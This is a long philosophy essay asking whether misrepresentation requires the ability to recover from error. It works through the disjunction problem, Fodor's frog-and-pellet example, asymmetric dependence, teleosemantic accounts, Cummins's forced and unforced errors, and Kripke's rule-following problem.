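# Does misrepresentation require the ability to recover from error?

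## Content, error and the disjunction problem

Mental representation is the capacity of states of a mind or brain to be about things, such as a belief about the weather, a memory of a street or the sight of a dog. Philosophers call what such a state represents its *content*. The content determines when the state is accurate. A belief with the content "it is sunny today" is accurate on sunny days and inaccurate on others. The physical state that carries the content, such as a pattern of neural activity, is the *vehicle*. A vehicle has causes and effects like any other physical state, and philosophers of mind have long tried to explain how such a state can also be wrong.

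Suppose a woman sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. Her brain enters the same kind of state as when she sees horses by day. Call that kind of state H. H is the vehicle, and most people would say its content is "horse". *Misrepresentation* is applying a state to something that its content does not fit, as she does when she applies H to the cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes the same elements in the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat.

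Whether the woman is mistaken depends heavily on the content of H. If H had meant "large four-legged animal", she would have been right about the same cow. So anyone who calls her mistaken needs to explain why H means "horse" and not something broader.

Error gets so much attention because many things carry information without ever being wrong. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out in 1957 that spots can mean measles only if the patient has measles. If she does not, the spots never meant measles, whatever the doctor thought. A belief that she has measles, however, keeps its content even if she is healthy. Many philosophers therefore treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential to genuine representation. Most of them also want to explain that capacity without appealing to meaning, belief or interpretation, because these themselves need explaining.

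### Why a simple causal theory leaves no room for error

The simplest explanation of content is that a state means whatever causes states of its kind. If horses cause state H, for example, then H means "horse". The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did not hold this view, called it the crude causal theory. It has trouble explaining how someone can make a mistake.

1. Horses cause H in the woman, so according to the theory H is about horses.
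2. Tonight a cow causes H.
3. H is about whatever causes it, so H is about cows as well.
4. The content of H is therefore not "horse" but "horse or cow".
5. The animal behind the hedge is a horse or a cow, because it is a cow. Her state fits it, and she has made no mistake.

The argument works for any error, not just one about cows, because the error itself supplies the extra cause that the theory then includes in the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of a fox that someone takes for a dog in poor light. Cummins (1989), in the chapter *Covariance II*, states the result: "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content." The difficulty became known as the *disjunction problem*, after the logician's word for an "or" statement, and the encyclopedia traces it to a 1984 paper by Fodor.

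Cummins raises two objections to the obvious reply that only reliable causes should count and that cows hardly ever cause H. First, a sufficiently detailed description of the situation (this cow, at this distance, in this darkness) will pick out circumstances in which the cow does reliably cause H. Second, some mistakes are reliable even without such a description. A person may take shrews for mice every time. If reliable causes fix content, that person's "mouse" state covers shrews too, so the most persistent errors are the first to be counted as correct.

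The disjunction problem also arises without error. Talk of a friend's childhood dog can make someone think of a childhood cat. The person has made no mistake, yet the crude theory implies that the thought means "cat or talk of dogs". A good theory has to deal with such cases too, but the question of what counts as a mistake concerns only cases in which the wrong thing causes the state and the thinker applies the state to it.

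### The frog and its three contents

The standard example comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959), which reported that a frog will starve with food all around it if the food does not move. The frog chooses what to eat by size and movement alone. It leaps at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and a dangled bit of meat or any other small moving object easily fools it.

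"Fools" is the experimenters' word, and philosophers have argued over whether they were entitled to it. In the philosophers' version someone flicks a small pellet past the frog, of the kind that an air gun fires (the literature calls it a "bee-bee"), and the frog snaps it up as it would a fly. Some neural state in the frog comes between the sight and the snap. Flies set it off and so do pellets. Three candidates for its content come up again and again, and they differ over which snaps are mistakes:

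| Content of the state | Fly | Pellet | Small dark scrap of meat on a thread | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | correct | error | error | error |
| "fly or pellet" | correct | correct | error | error |
| "small dark moving thing" | correct | correct | correct | error |

The last column matters because frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch hands and even their own limbs, while healthy frogs leave the hand alone. So the bottom row still leaves some room for error, though very little for a healthy frog.

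The frog's behaviour doesn't show which row is right, because it snaps in the same way in every case. "Fly or pellet" may seem the least plausible of the three, since a frog that cannot tell flies from pellets can hardly have a separate concept of each to join with an "or". Roche and Sober agree in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, and think the "or" is something of a distraction. The same puzzle arises if the rival to "fly" is "dark object". If all flies are dark objects but not all dark objects are flies, a frog whose state means "fly" is more likely to be wrong than one whose state means "dark object". The puzzle is why anyone should ascribe the riskier content when the safer one fits everything the frog does.

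In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) draws on earlier work by Karen Neander and calls the two options *ambitious* and *modest* content. Ambitious content goes beyond what the system can now tell apart, and so leaves room for error, while modest content stays close to those limits. If someone's concept means "apple", applying it to a wax apple is a mistake, but if it means "apple-looking thing", applying it is correct. For the frog, "fly" is ambitious and "small dark moving thing" is modest.

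Buckner also notes that ambitious ascriptions of content treat counterevidence oddly. If an electron failed to attract a positive charge, physicists would take that as evidence against their theory of electrons, not as a mistake by the electron. Yet when a person calls a wax apple an apple, psychologists say that she made a mistake and keep the hypothesis that she has a concept of apples. That is often reasonable, but the same reasoning could protect almost any hypothesis about content. For example, someone could claim that a frog's state means "fly on a Tuesday" and count its responses to flies on other days as errors. Something other than the creature's current ability to discriminate must therefore fix an ambitious content, because such content by definition goes beyond what the creature can currently discriminate.

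It would be a mistake to conclude that error is merely a nuisance which a sensible theory should keep to a minimum. Roche and Sober compare two imaginary frogs. One forms the belief "fly or pellet" whenever either comes past, is never wrong about that, and eats both. The other sorts what it sees into flies and pellets, sometimes incorrectly, and eats only what it takes for a fly. Let *s*₁ be the probability that a fly is present and *s*₂ the probability that a pellet is. A fly is worth *b* to the frog and a swallowed pellet costs it *c*. The sorting frog takes a fly for a pellet with probability *e*₁ and a pellet for a fly with probability *e*₂. It does better than the cautious frog exactly when

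*c* · *s*₂ · (1 − *e*₂) > *b* · *s*₁ · *e*₁

The left side is the harm the frog avoids by refusing pellets, and the right side is the benefit it misses by refusing flies. Suppose that pellets are five times as common as flies (*s*₂ = 5/8, *s*₁ = 1/8), that eating a pellet does 80 units of harm, and that eating a fly brings 2 units of benefit. A frog that misclassifies nine in ten pellets and nine in ten flies then avoids 5 units of harm and misses about 0.2 units of benefit, so natural selection can favour a creature that is wrong most of the time over one that is never wrong.

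However, this does not settle what the original frog's state means, because the frog in the philosophers' story snaps at every pellet, while the sorting frog turns some down.

### Three ways of keeping the error

Most attempts to repair the causal theory let only some of a state's causes fix its content. One proposal counts only the causes that operate in ideal conditions. Only horses would set off H in daylight and at close range, so H means "horse", and it is in error when a cow sets it off in the dark. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without already knowing the content. Cohen observes in *Information and Content* that a microscope is indispensable for spotting a paramecium but useless for spotting an aardvark. Better light also won't help the frog much if any small moving object will fool it.

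Function-based accounts (also called teleosemantics) start from what natural selection or learning favoured a state for. Selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise, and a heart that cannot pump is still a heart, but one that fails to perform its function. Perhaps a representational state can fail in the same way. It is hard to say, though, what the frog's state is for. Ruth Millikan holds that it means "frog food", since snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so the frog is in error about the pellet. Neander replies that the frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutrition, and prefers something like "small, dark, moving thing", which is true of the pellet. Schulte (2012), in *How Frogs See the World*, also argues against Millikan, saying that "frog food" fits badly with the best scientific explanations of what frogs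 do. Fodor objected that selection cannot favour snapping at flies over snapping at flies-or-pellets, because if all the flies-or-pellets in the pond are in fact flies, both work equally well. Most philosophers count such indeterminacy against a theory, though Bergman (2024) thinks that function-based accounts can accept some of it.

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, is *asymmetric dependence*. Pellets trigger the frog's state only because flies do, and not the reverse. Cohen spells the idea out with a pair of conditionals, which for the frog come to this:

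- If flies did not trigger the state, pellets would not trigger it either.
- If pellets did not trigger the state, flies still would.

When both hold, the state means "fly" and the pellet is an error. If the state meant "fly or pellet", neither link would depend on the other. Fodor intends the dependence to hold at a given moment, not historically, because a child might learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures and still mean the animal by it. He also claims only that such a pattern is enough for content, not that every state with content must show it.

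The idea works well for the woman at the hedge. Cows set off H only because they look like horses in the dark, so if horses did not set it off, cows would not either. But if she learned to check for horns and cows stopped setting it off, horses still would.

The two conditionals may not be true together. In Cummins's example, a shrew sets off the "mouse" state by having a mousey look, so either of two links could break: the one from the animal to the look, or the one from the look to the state. If the link from the look to the state breaks, neither mice nor shrews set off the state, so the dependence runs in both directions. If the link between mice and the mousey look breaks (because of a disfiguring disease, say), shrews still set off the state, so the dependence of shrews on mice disappears. Fodor gets his asymmetry only by breaking one link to test the first conditional and the other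 to test the second. Cummins admits he has no conclusive argument against doing that, but doubts that anything that needs such careful handling can explain why a state means what it does. Putnam raises a similar worry about the word "cat" in *A Theory of Reference*. If pictures of cats stopped prompting people to say the word, the most likely reason might be that most people no longer knew what cats looked like, and then cats would seldom prompt it either.

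These objections are serious, but the second conditional is easy to make sense of for a person. If a person learned to tell shrews from mice, shrews would stop setting off the "mouse" state and mice would continue to. The woman could climb over the hedge for a closer look. For pellets to stop setting off the frog's state while flies continued to, the frog would have to tell the two apart, and in the philosophers' version of the story it has no way to do so. Fodor drew this line between people and frogs in a remark about recovering from mistakes. If the line belongs there, the frog that swallows a pellet may be unlucky without being mistaken, and Lettvin and colleagues did not, strictly speaking, fool it. That conclusion would be surprising, and it rests on an assumption that none of the three strategies states outright, namely that a system must be able to correct an error before we may call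 it an error.

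## The argument from recovery

Fodor made the remark in *A Theory of Content* (1990), where he compares the frog with himself and Shakespeare's Macbeth. Fodor sometimes swats at something that only looks like a fly, and Macbeth starts at a dagger that is not there. Fodor writes that he and Macbeth "are both in a position to recover" from their mistakes, but the frog is not. He argues that frogs are "prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever" because they cannot tell the pellets from flies at all. Buckner, who quotes the passage, calls it prescient.

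Fodor also mentions that he usually swats only when there is a fly, and that Macbeth mostly startles only when there is a dagger. This frequency can't be what separates them from the frog, because how often a creature is right depends on its surroundings. In an ordinary pond, where air-gun pellets are rare, the frog also snaps mostly at food. And a duck hunter who spent a season among plastic decoys could be wrong about most of the "ducks" he saw and still mean *duck*, though unlike the frog he has a way of finding out that he was wrong.

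When Macbeth reaches for the handle, his hand closes on nothing and he decides that no dagger is there, but he still sees one. So recovery doesn't require the misleading appearance to go away. Macbeth recovers because he stops taking what he sees for a dagger, while a real dagger would still pass the test of touch that this one failed.

### The argument in four steps

Fodor did not turn the remark into a formal argument that the frog makes no mistake, but one is easy to reconstruct. Let F be the things that a state supposedly means, such as flies, and let G be other things that set it off, such as pellets.

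1. A system misapplies a state to a G only if the state means F and not "F or G".
2. If the state means F and not "F or G", something about the system makes it so.
3. If the system would treat Fs and Gs alike in every circumstance open to it, nothing about the system makes it so.
4. Therefore, a system can misapply the state to a G only if there is some circumstance open to it in which it would treat Fs and Gs differently.

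The woman who mistook a cow for a horse meets this condition, since seeing the animal in daylight would be enough to correct her. The frog does not meet it as philosophers describe the case, though real frogs and toads are a separate question.

Premise 1 is the disjunction problem again. The problem applies to Macbeth too, since he would have made no mistake if his state had meant "dagger-like appearance". Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* discusses Fodor's reason for thinking that human concepts are not about appearances. A person who knows enough about cows can spot one from almost anything, even a whiff or glimpse, so there is no definite list of appearances for the concept to be about. This reason doesn't apply to the frog, which has more or less one way of spotting a fly.

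Premise 2 rules out brute facts about content. Boghossian asks why aboutness has to rest on anything more basic. Anyone who understands moral concepts can see that two cases alike in every other respect cannot differ morally, but he finds that reflecting on the concept of aboutness shows nothing similar. However, if we give up premise 2 and allow content to have no basis, nothing prevents someone from insisting that the frog's state means "fly on a Tuesday", and it is hard to see how anyone could argue about the pellet at all.

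Most of the argument's problems are in premise 3, and much of the difficulty comes from an ambiguity in the words "about the system". If they cover only the system's present dispositions, premise 3 is close to a truism, but premise 2 becomes doubtful, because content might depend on something else. If they also cover the system's past, premise 2 looks safer, but premise 3 is open to question, because two creatures could behave alike in every circumstance and still have different histories, and function-based accounts hold that history can fix content. So anyone who uses the argument has to defend the claim that present dispositions alone fix content. Fodor, who rejected function-based accounts, had some reason to accept that claim, but Millikan has none.

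The conclusion also needs tightening, since any difference in treatment would satisfy it, including the wrong one. Suppose a farmer dresses his horses in horned cowhides for a village fair. At dusk, over the hedge, his cows would set off H in the woman and his horses would not. Nobody would infer that H means "cow" and that she has been wrong about horses all her life. The conclusion should require that the state still responds to Fs and no longer responds to Gs. We also need an explanation of why daylight counts and the costumes don't. A defender of Fodor can say that the costumes hide particular horses without breaking the general link between horses and H, whereas learning to look for horns would break the link between cows and H.

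Fodor's own theory leads to something very like step 4. He criticised other theories for assuming that there are situations in which only the right things can set off a state, since people think of cows for all sorts of reasons and their thoughts are still about cows. Boghossian argues that asymmetric dependence needs such a situation too. Suppose that cows, cats and yaks all set off someone's "cow" state, and that the cats and yaks do so only because cows do. One would expect there to be a possible world in which only cows set it off. Suppose instead that cows and cats set it off in some worlds, and cows and yaks in others, but that there is no world in which only cows do. Then the state might just as well depend on a more complicated condition built from those two pairs, and nothing would single out cows.

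Step 4 is less demanding than this in one respect, because it concerns only what a thinker takes to be a cow, so it doesn't matter if talk of milk makes him think of one. But it is more demanding in another respect, because the circumstance has to be available to the system in question. Frogs presumably have better eyes and ignore pellets in some possible world, but that doesn't make the circumstance available to actual frogs.

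### Is recovery part of the content or evidence of it?

On a *constitutive* reading of Fodor's remark, being able to recover is part of what makes the state mean "fly". On an *evidential* reading, something else makes the state mean "fly", and recovery is a sign that the state has that meaning.

Suppose that the woman at the hedge has a stroke a few minutes after her mistake and can never again tell horses from cows. If recovery is only evidence, H can still mean "horse", although she can no longer show that it does. If the ability to recover is part of what gives H its content, H may no longer mean "horse" after the stroke. If so, her confusion stops being a mistake when she has the stroke. This is an odd result, and a constitutive theorist will probably want to count abilities that she had before the stroke.

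The numbered argument is constitutive, since premise 3 is about what makes a state mean what it does. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski instead read Fodor as treating the ability to detect an error as evidence that a content was part of someone's psychology, an idea they say he did not explore extensively. They contrast him with the cognitive scientist Mark Bickhard, who made error detection a test that any naturalistic account of content has to pass. Their own position is less clear, because they describe error detection as evidence for "understanding (and determining)" the contents of vehicles, and determining a content can mean finding out what it is or making it what it is.

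Fodor's remark that recovery "distinguishes our case from the frog's" fits either reading, but his theory fits the evidential one better. In that theory, asymmetric dependence fixes content, and a person's ability to stop swatting at pellets while still swatting at flies is strong evidence that the dependence holds. But since he offered the dependence only as a sufficient condition, his theory does not imply that a frog's state without it fails to mean "fly", though it also gives no reason to think that the state does mean "fly".

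The evidential reading still has consequences for the frog. If recovery is evidence for ambitious content, then failure to recover in the same conditions has to be evidence against it. Let *r*₁ be the probability that a creature comes to leave pellets alone, after plenty of exposure to them, if its state means "fly". Let *r*₂ be the same probability if its state means "small dark moving thing". Then:

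- a recovery multiplies the odds in favour of "fly" by *r*₁ / *r*₂;
- a failure multiplies them by (1 − *r*₁) / (1 − *r*₂), which is less than 1 whenever *r*₁ is greater than *r*₂.

Suppose, for illustration, that *r*₁ is 0.9 and *r*₂ is 0.2. A recovery then multiplies the odds by 4.5, and a failure to recover divides them by eight. But if *r*₁ is only 0.3, a failure lowers the odds by just an eighth. The dispute is more or less about the value of *r*₁. Someone who thinks that many creatures have ambitious contents and no means of correcting them will set it low, and will learn little from the frog's persistence. *r*₂ is also above zero, because a creature whose state meant "small dark moving thing" could learn to avoid pellets that made it ill without correcting any mistake.

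An observer can also have evidence of error without seeing recovery. Bielecka and Miłkowski describe Alice, a student who waits at a stop for a bus service that ended the day before. We can conclude that she has a false belief without watching her recover, because the belief explains why a sensible person is doing something pointless. Bielecka and Miłkowski say much the same of a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has taken away. This reasoning is harder to apply to the frog. Snapping at every small dark moving thing is a good policy in most ponds, so an observer can explain the snap without supposing that the frog is mistaken.

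### Being wrong and being able to find out

Critics of the constitutive reading can charge it with verificationism, the doctrine that a factual statement is meaningful only if someone could in principle check it. The doctrine was popular among the logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s, but few philosophers accept it today. Some errors may be impossible to discover. If a man believes that a coin he dropped overboard landed heads up, and it landed tails up, he is wrong even if nobody could ever recover the coin. Premise 3 can look like the same confusion because it seems to move from "the frog could never find out that this was not a fly" to "the frog was not wrong to take it for one".

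However, the argument does not require that every error be discoverable. The man can tell heads from tails when a coin is in his palm. He has no access to this particular coin, but what he means by "heads" doesn't depend on that access. A defender of premise 3 can say that cases like the coin in his palm fix what his concept is about. How this coin landed then determines whether he is right, however far down it lies.

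The frog has nothing that corresponds to the coin in the palm, because it can't tell a fly from a pellet in any situation open to it. Everyone agrees that the thing was a pellet, so it doesn't help to point out that there can be facts a creature can't discover. The disagreement is over whether the frog's state ever had anything to do with the difference between pellets and flies. Anyone who says that the frog was wrong needs to explain what made "fly" the standard.

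A defender cannot fully escape the charge by saying that premise 3 concerns content, not truth, because verificationism was also a doctrine about meaning. The two differ only in degree, since the positivists wanted a possible check for each statement, while premise 3 requires only that each concept make a difference somewhere.

Requiring the ability to recover from error may be too strong. In the 1970s, Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms. On his own, he would always treat the two trees alike. The recovery argument can handle this case if he is allowed to consult a botanist, since he would then call only the elms "elms". But then the botanist is telling the trees apart, and it is less clear what Putnam himself must be able to do.

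### Fodor's later view of concepts

In the late 1990s Fodor began to argue that nothing epistemic, such as an ability to recognise the things that fall under a concept, can be part of what makes it the concept it is. An ability to tell flies from pellets looks like a clear example of something epistemic, so the constitutive reading of his 1990 remark conflicts with his later view.

His argument starts from how concepts combine. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, list the assumptions behind his 1998 book on concepts, including that mental representations are the basic bearers of content and that thinking is computation. On this picture, the concept RED APPLE has RED and APPLE as parts. That explains how people can think endlessly many new thoughts (*productivity*), and why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John (*systematicity*).

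In *The Fodorian Fallacy*, Recanati (2002) sets out the next step and then attacks it. Fodor holds that a property can be essential to a concept only if it *composes*, meaning that a concept has the property if and only if the complex concepts that contain it do. Suppose the conditions for having a concept did not compose. Having RED might require conditions A, B and C, while having RED APPLE required A, B, E, F and G. Someone who met every condition for RED APPLE but failed C would then have the concept of a red apple without the concept of red, which is impossible if RED is part of RED APPLE.

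Epistemic abilities do not compose. A person may be able to recognise water but not water tanks, and if she can recognise the tanks, that ability need not depend on her ability to recognise water. Fodor concludes that the ability to recognise water is no part of the concept WATER. The same reasoning would count against the claim that having a concept requires the ability to recover from error. Someone can have the concept of a fly that hatched before noon without being able to correct her mistakes about which flies did. The ability to correct mistakes does not carry over from FLY to this complex concept, so by Fodor's rule that whatever is essential to a concept must carry over, it is not essential to FLY.

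Recanati agrees that epistemic abilities do not compose but denies that Fodor's conclusion follows. If RED requires an ability to recognise red things, and RED is part of RED APPLE, then nobody can have RED APPLE without that ability. He calls this *simple inheritance*, and it is all we need to explain productivity and systematicity. Fodor asks for *compositional inheritance*, on which RED APPLE would also require its own ability, to recognise red apples. Fodor sometimes added that without compositional inheritance, one can only stipulate that complex concepts inherit the requirements of their parts. Recanati answers that this follows from the assumption that complex concepts have parts.

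Recanati's reply is convincing and also helps answer the charge of verificationism. It suggests that a recovery requirement should apply to simple concepts, not separately to every complex concept built from them. The man at sea can't correct his belief that the coin on the seabed shows heads, but he can correct his use of "coin" and "heads" elsewhere. A constitutive theorist can therefore accept that there are many errors nobody will ever be able to correct.

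Refuting one argument for Fodor's later view does not refute the view, so the conflict with the constitutive reading remains. The evidential reading removes this conflict. Doctors diagnose measles from the spots, though the spots are not what makes the illness measles. In the same way, Fodor could hold that recovery shows that someone has the concept of a fly, even though no such ability is part of the concept. But he could then no longer use the frog's inability to recover from error as proof that its state does not mean "fly".

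It may also be possible to keep part of the constitutive reading. Fodor allowed that almost any cue, combined with almost any theory, can lead a person to a cow. Similarly, one could say that a state means "fly" only if in some circumstance flies set it off and pellets don't, without making any particular way of telling them apart part of the concept. One person might use a magnifying glass and another might ask a friend. This condition requires no particular ability to recognise flies, so it is arguably not epistemic in the sense that Fodor rejected. Whether the frog's state meets it depends on which changes to the frog or its circumstances are allowed. A magnifying glass wouldn't help the frog, but a different brain would. It is not obvious, though, that a frog with a different brain would be the same frog recovering from its error.

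## What "could in principle recover" allows

The recovery requirement says that a system can misapply a concept only if it could come to apply it correctly in the same kind of case. Almost any creature could tell flies from pellets if enough about it were different, so the requirement means little until its defenders say what has to stay the same. The table lists five versions from strict to lax, each also allowing everything in the rows above it. The frog in the table is the fictional one from the philosophers' story.

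| What may change | The woman at the hedge | The frog |
|---|---|---|
| Only the view | recovers in daylight | snaps at pellets in any light |
| The evidence | recovers when the "horse" moos | still snaps with a stomach full of pellets |
| What the system has learned | can learn to look for horns | recovers only if frogs can learn the difference |
| Help from others | can ask the farmer | could react to a helper's signals |
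| The senses and the brain | recovers | recovers |

The strictest version allows only a better look. Landrum (2022), in *Coordination, Content, and Conflation*, describes a familiar approach to error in which the test is what you would say "if you had a better look". The frog fails this test because, although it would ignore a pellet hanging still in the air, it would also ignore a motionless fly. The test is too strict for people as well, since a good wax apple looks like an apple from every side and most people would find out only by biting it.

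The second version lets the person gather more evidence by biting the apple. It doesn't help this frog, which has swallowed many pellets without changing its response.

Once we allow training, the frog's case depends on what frogs can learn, which is a question for biologists. However, Fodor insisted that only present dispositions count, and it is unclear whether dispositions a creature would have only after training count as present. Training can also fail. Cummins suggests in *Covariance II* that learning about shrews might only make people unsure whenever they saw a shrew or a mouse. Even experts who fully understood the difference, and knew they could be wrong, might do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

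Cummins also describes a case in which someone needs help from others to discover her error. The children of a tribe learn to catch mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one, but she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't. Cummins, who uses the story against asymmetric dependence, takes her state to mean "mouse", and this is hard to deny. Like Putnam with his elms, she needs an expert to tell the two apart, and the medicine woman who makes the potion can do this. A recovery requirement that ruled out all help would imply that Broomhilda can't mistake a shrew for a mouse.

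If any help counts, though, the frog could in principle recover too. A biologist could flash a light that makes the frog freeze whenever the approaching object is a pellet, and the frog would then snap only at flies. But only the biologist is distinguishing flies from pellets. She could just as easily flash the light every day except Tuesday, and nobody would conclude that the frog's state means "fly on a Tuesday". Having many helpers is not enough either. Boghossian points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) that a cow that looks like a horse on a dark night would fool 17,000 other people as easily as it fools him.

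The requirement that a system could in principle recover from error excludes almost nothing. Any frog could tell flies from pellets if it had the right extra organ, and a thermostat could tell a warm room from a candle held beneath it if it had a camera and some circuitry. The requirement also rules out few contents, because another organ could let the frog distinguish flies that hatched before noon from other flies. Boghossian points out that a tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that this doesn't give it the ability to overtake hares. He adds that nobody has a systematic account of which idealisations are permissible.

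The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports a partial answer from his later work. We can say that a glass would break if someone struck it on the star Alpha Centauri, because its physical make-up would be the same there as here. But to add numbers of any size, a person would need, say, a brain as big as the universe. Such a brain would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not make her a potential world champion.

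This suggests allowing changes that leave the creature's nature alone. Better light would count, but a new sense organ would not. Training would count when it uses a capacity to learn that the creature already has. That is probably the most reasonable place to draw the line, though the line isn't sharp, because a tadpole, for example, grows new organs as part of its nature.

### Forced and unforced errors

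Training may give a creature new concepts as well as improve its use of the ones it has. In *More about Error*, Cummins draws a relevant distinction, borrowed from tennis, between *unforced* and *forced* errors. In both, a system applies a representation *r*, from its scheme for some domain, to a target that *r* does not represent. The error is unforced if another representation in the scheme does represent the target, and forced if none does.

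A zoologist who mistakes a vole for a mouse makes an unforced error, because she has the concept of a vole but failed to use it. If someone who has never heard of voles makes the same mistake, the error may be forced. Cummins's other examples include the Fahrenheit scale, which cannot represent ratios of temperature. Eighty degrees Fahrenheit, for instance, is not twice as hot as forty.

Forced errors are not always unrecoverable, so a recovery requirement would not exclude all of them. The person with no concept of voles might notice the animal's short tail and decide that it is not a mouse after all. She still has no concept that fits voles in particular, but she has stopped applying the wrong one, which is all that recovery requires. An error is forced in a stronger sense when the system has to give some answer and has no right one to give. The frog is not in that position, because it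 can always sit still.

An error can also persist when the system has everything it needs to represent the target. English grammar allows speakers to put clauses inside clauses without limit, but listeners get lost at a depth of about three, apparently because their short-term memory runs out. Cummins uses this case to distinguish what a scheme can represent from what a system can do with it. A listener who misunderstands a deeply nested sentence knows the grammar needed to interpret it correctly and could work out its meaning on paper, but may never do so by ear.

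Cummins divides learning similarly. Learning can increase what a system can represent, improve its use of what it can already represent, or improve its inferences so that it makes fewer unforced errors. Only the first kind adds to the scheme, and a defender of the requirement has to decide whether it counts as recovery. If it doesn't, some obvious errors no longer count as misrepresentation. Newton, for example, was wrong about physical space because he described it with Euclidean geometry, and he had no other geometry to use. If the first kind does count as recovery, Newton could have recovered by learning a new geometry, but a frog that acquired an entirely new concept would also have recovered. Cummins thinks forced errors can be hard to correct because a new scheme changes the system's architecture, which makes this kind of learning similar to growing a new organ.

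Forced errors still look like real errors. Followers of the psychologist Jean Piaget think that first graders get word problems in arithmetic wrong because they lack the means to represent them, while their opponents blame slips in processing. Nobody thinks the children's answers would be correct if Piaget's followers were right. A defender of the recovery requirement can reply that the teacher's question sets the standard for the children, whereas nobody has asked the frog a question. Cummins can accept forced errors because he distinguishes what a representation is applied to from what it represents, and denies that its use determines its content. Anyone who thinks that present dispositions determine content cannot explain forced errors this way.

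### A hundred snaps

An example with invented numbers shows how much we could learn from training a frog. The frog snaps at every small dark thing that flies past, and 90 of its first 100 snaps are at flies and 10 are at pellets. Then an experimenter coats the pellets with something bitter. Unlike the frog in the philosophers' story, this one learns, and it now snaps at only 5% of pellets but still at every fly. Of the next 1,000 things to pass, 900 are flies and 100 are pellets, so it snaps 905 times. We also have to assume that the neural state itself has changed in this way, because otherwise the frog might register every pellet as before and merely hold back its tongue.

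| Candidate content | Errors in the first 100 snaps | Errors in the 905 later snaps | Things it fits that the trained frog ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| "insect" | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| "edible moving thing" | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| "fly or pellet" | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| "small dark moving thing" | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The training is strong evidence that the trained state has neither of the last two contents. If the state still meant "fly or pellet", it would be strange for a hungry frog in good light to overlook 95 pellets out of 100, even though ignoring a pellet isn't itself an error, since the frog doesn't represent the pellet as anything.

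"Fly", "insect" and "edible moving thing" all remain possible contents of the frog's representation, because every fly in the example is also an insect and an edible moving thing. Other tests could separate them. If the trained frog still went for a scrap of meat on a thread, that would count against "fly" and "insect".

Another possible content also survives the training. The frog must be using some visible difference between flies and pellets, perhaps that pellets glint. In that case, "small dark moving thing that does not glint" fits the trained frog as well as "fly" does. It may fit better, because if the five pellets that still seemed to fool the frog were too dusty to glint, then on this reading the frog was right about them. So the training has replaced one modest content with a slightly less modest one.

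### Was the old concept corrected?

Even if the trained state does mean "fly", the ten early snaps at pellets may not have been mistakes. There are two ways to tell the frog's history:

- The state meant "fly" from the start. The frog made ten mistakes in its first 100 snaps, and training made it more accurate.
- The state meant "small dark moving thing" at first, and the frog made no mistakes. Training gave it a new concept, "fly", which it now misapplies about once in 180 snaps.

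The second history oddly implies that the frog could not make mistakes until it was trained. But both histories fit every snap before and after the training, and the early snaps at pellets are mistakes only on the first.

A person's response to correction is often further evidence of what he meant. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, imagines someone who calls a distant horse a cow because he has the wrong idea of what cows look like. If his habits had made his word mean "horse or cow", he would have been right, and finding out what cows look like would give him no reason to change his mind. Accepting the correction makes sense only if he meant "cow" all along. When the frog stops snapping, it is not accepting or rejecting anything.

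Fred Dretske once proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period, and that mistakes become possible only afterwards. If the taste training is part of that period, the frog's early snaps came too soon to be mistakes. Cohen objects that there is rarely a principled line between the learning period and what follows, and that the proposal doesn't explain how innate states can misrepresent. The untrained frog's state is presumably innate. Buckner's answer, roughly, is that the direction of a system's learning determines what its earlier state meant.

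Landrum suggests, more radically, that many cases in which people misrecognize something involve no false belief under the old concept. If you take a horse in the dark for a cow, hear it whinny and think "Cows can whinny!", your thought may be true and about horses. Your mistake would be to connect it with your thoughts about cows. You would recover by undoing that connection, without correcting the old concept or acquiring a new one. Landrum calls this claim provocative and admits that it leaves open how anyone came to have a thought about horses in the first place. The claim is also hard to apply to a frog, which may have no other thoughts about flies to connect the new one with.

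### A disposition to correct is one more disposition

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known version of this problem. Kripke presented the argument as it struck him when he read Wittgenstein, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he did not endorse it. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic asks what makes it true that she has always meant addition by "plus". Her past answers are also consistent with her having meant *quaddition*, which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

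People are also disposed to get sums wrong, which is a problem for the natural reply that she was disposed all along to answer "125". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who regularly fails to carry and answers "28" to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what he means, then he means addition without carrying and 28 is the right answer, which is the disjunction problem in arithmetic.

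A defender of recovery will say that Smith would change his answer if he counted out two piles of 19 beans, and that this disposition shows what he meant. But a disposition to correct is just another disposition, and it can be mistaken too. On another day Smith might get 38, check it by his usual method and "correct" it to 28. He changes his answer after a check in both cases, and we call only the first change a correction because we already take him to mean addition.

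Boghossian draws the general lesson that a theory that bases meaning on dispositions has to select the right ones without relying on the notion of meaning, because some dispositions, such as the disposition to call cows "horse" on dark nights, are dispositions to make mistakes. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, thinks that defenders of such theories have no way to justify favouring some dispositions over others, such as counting what Smith says when rested and sober for more than what he says when tired and drunk.

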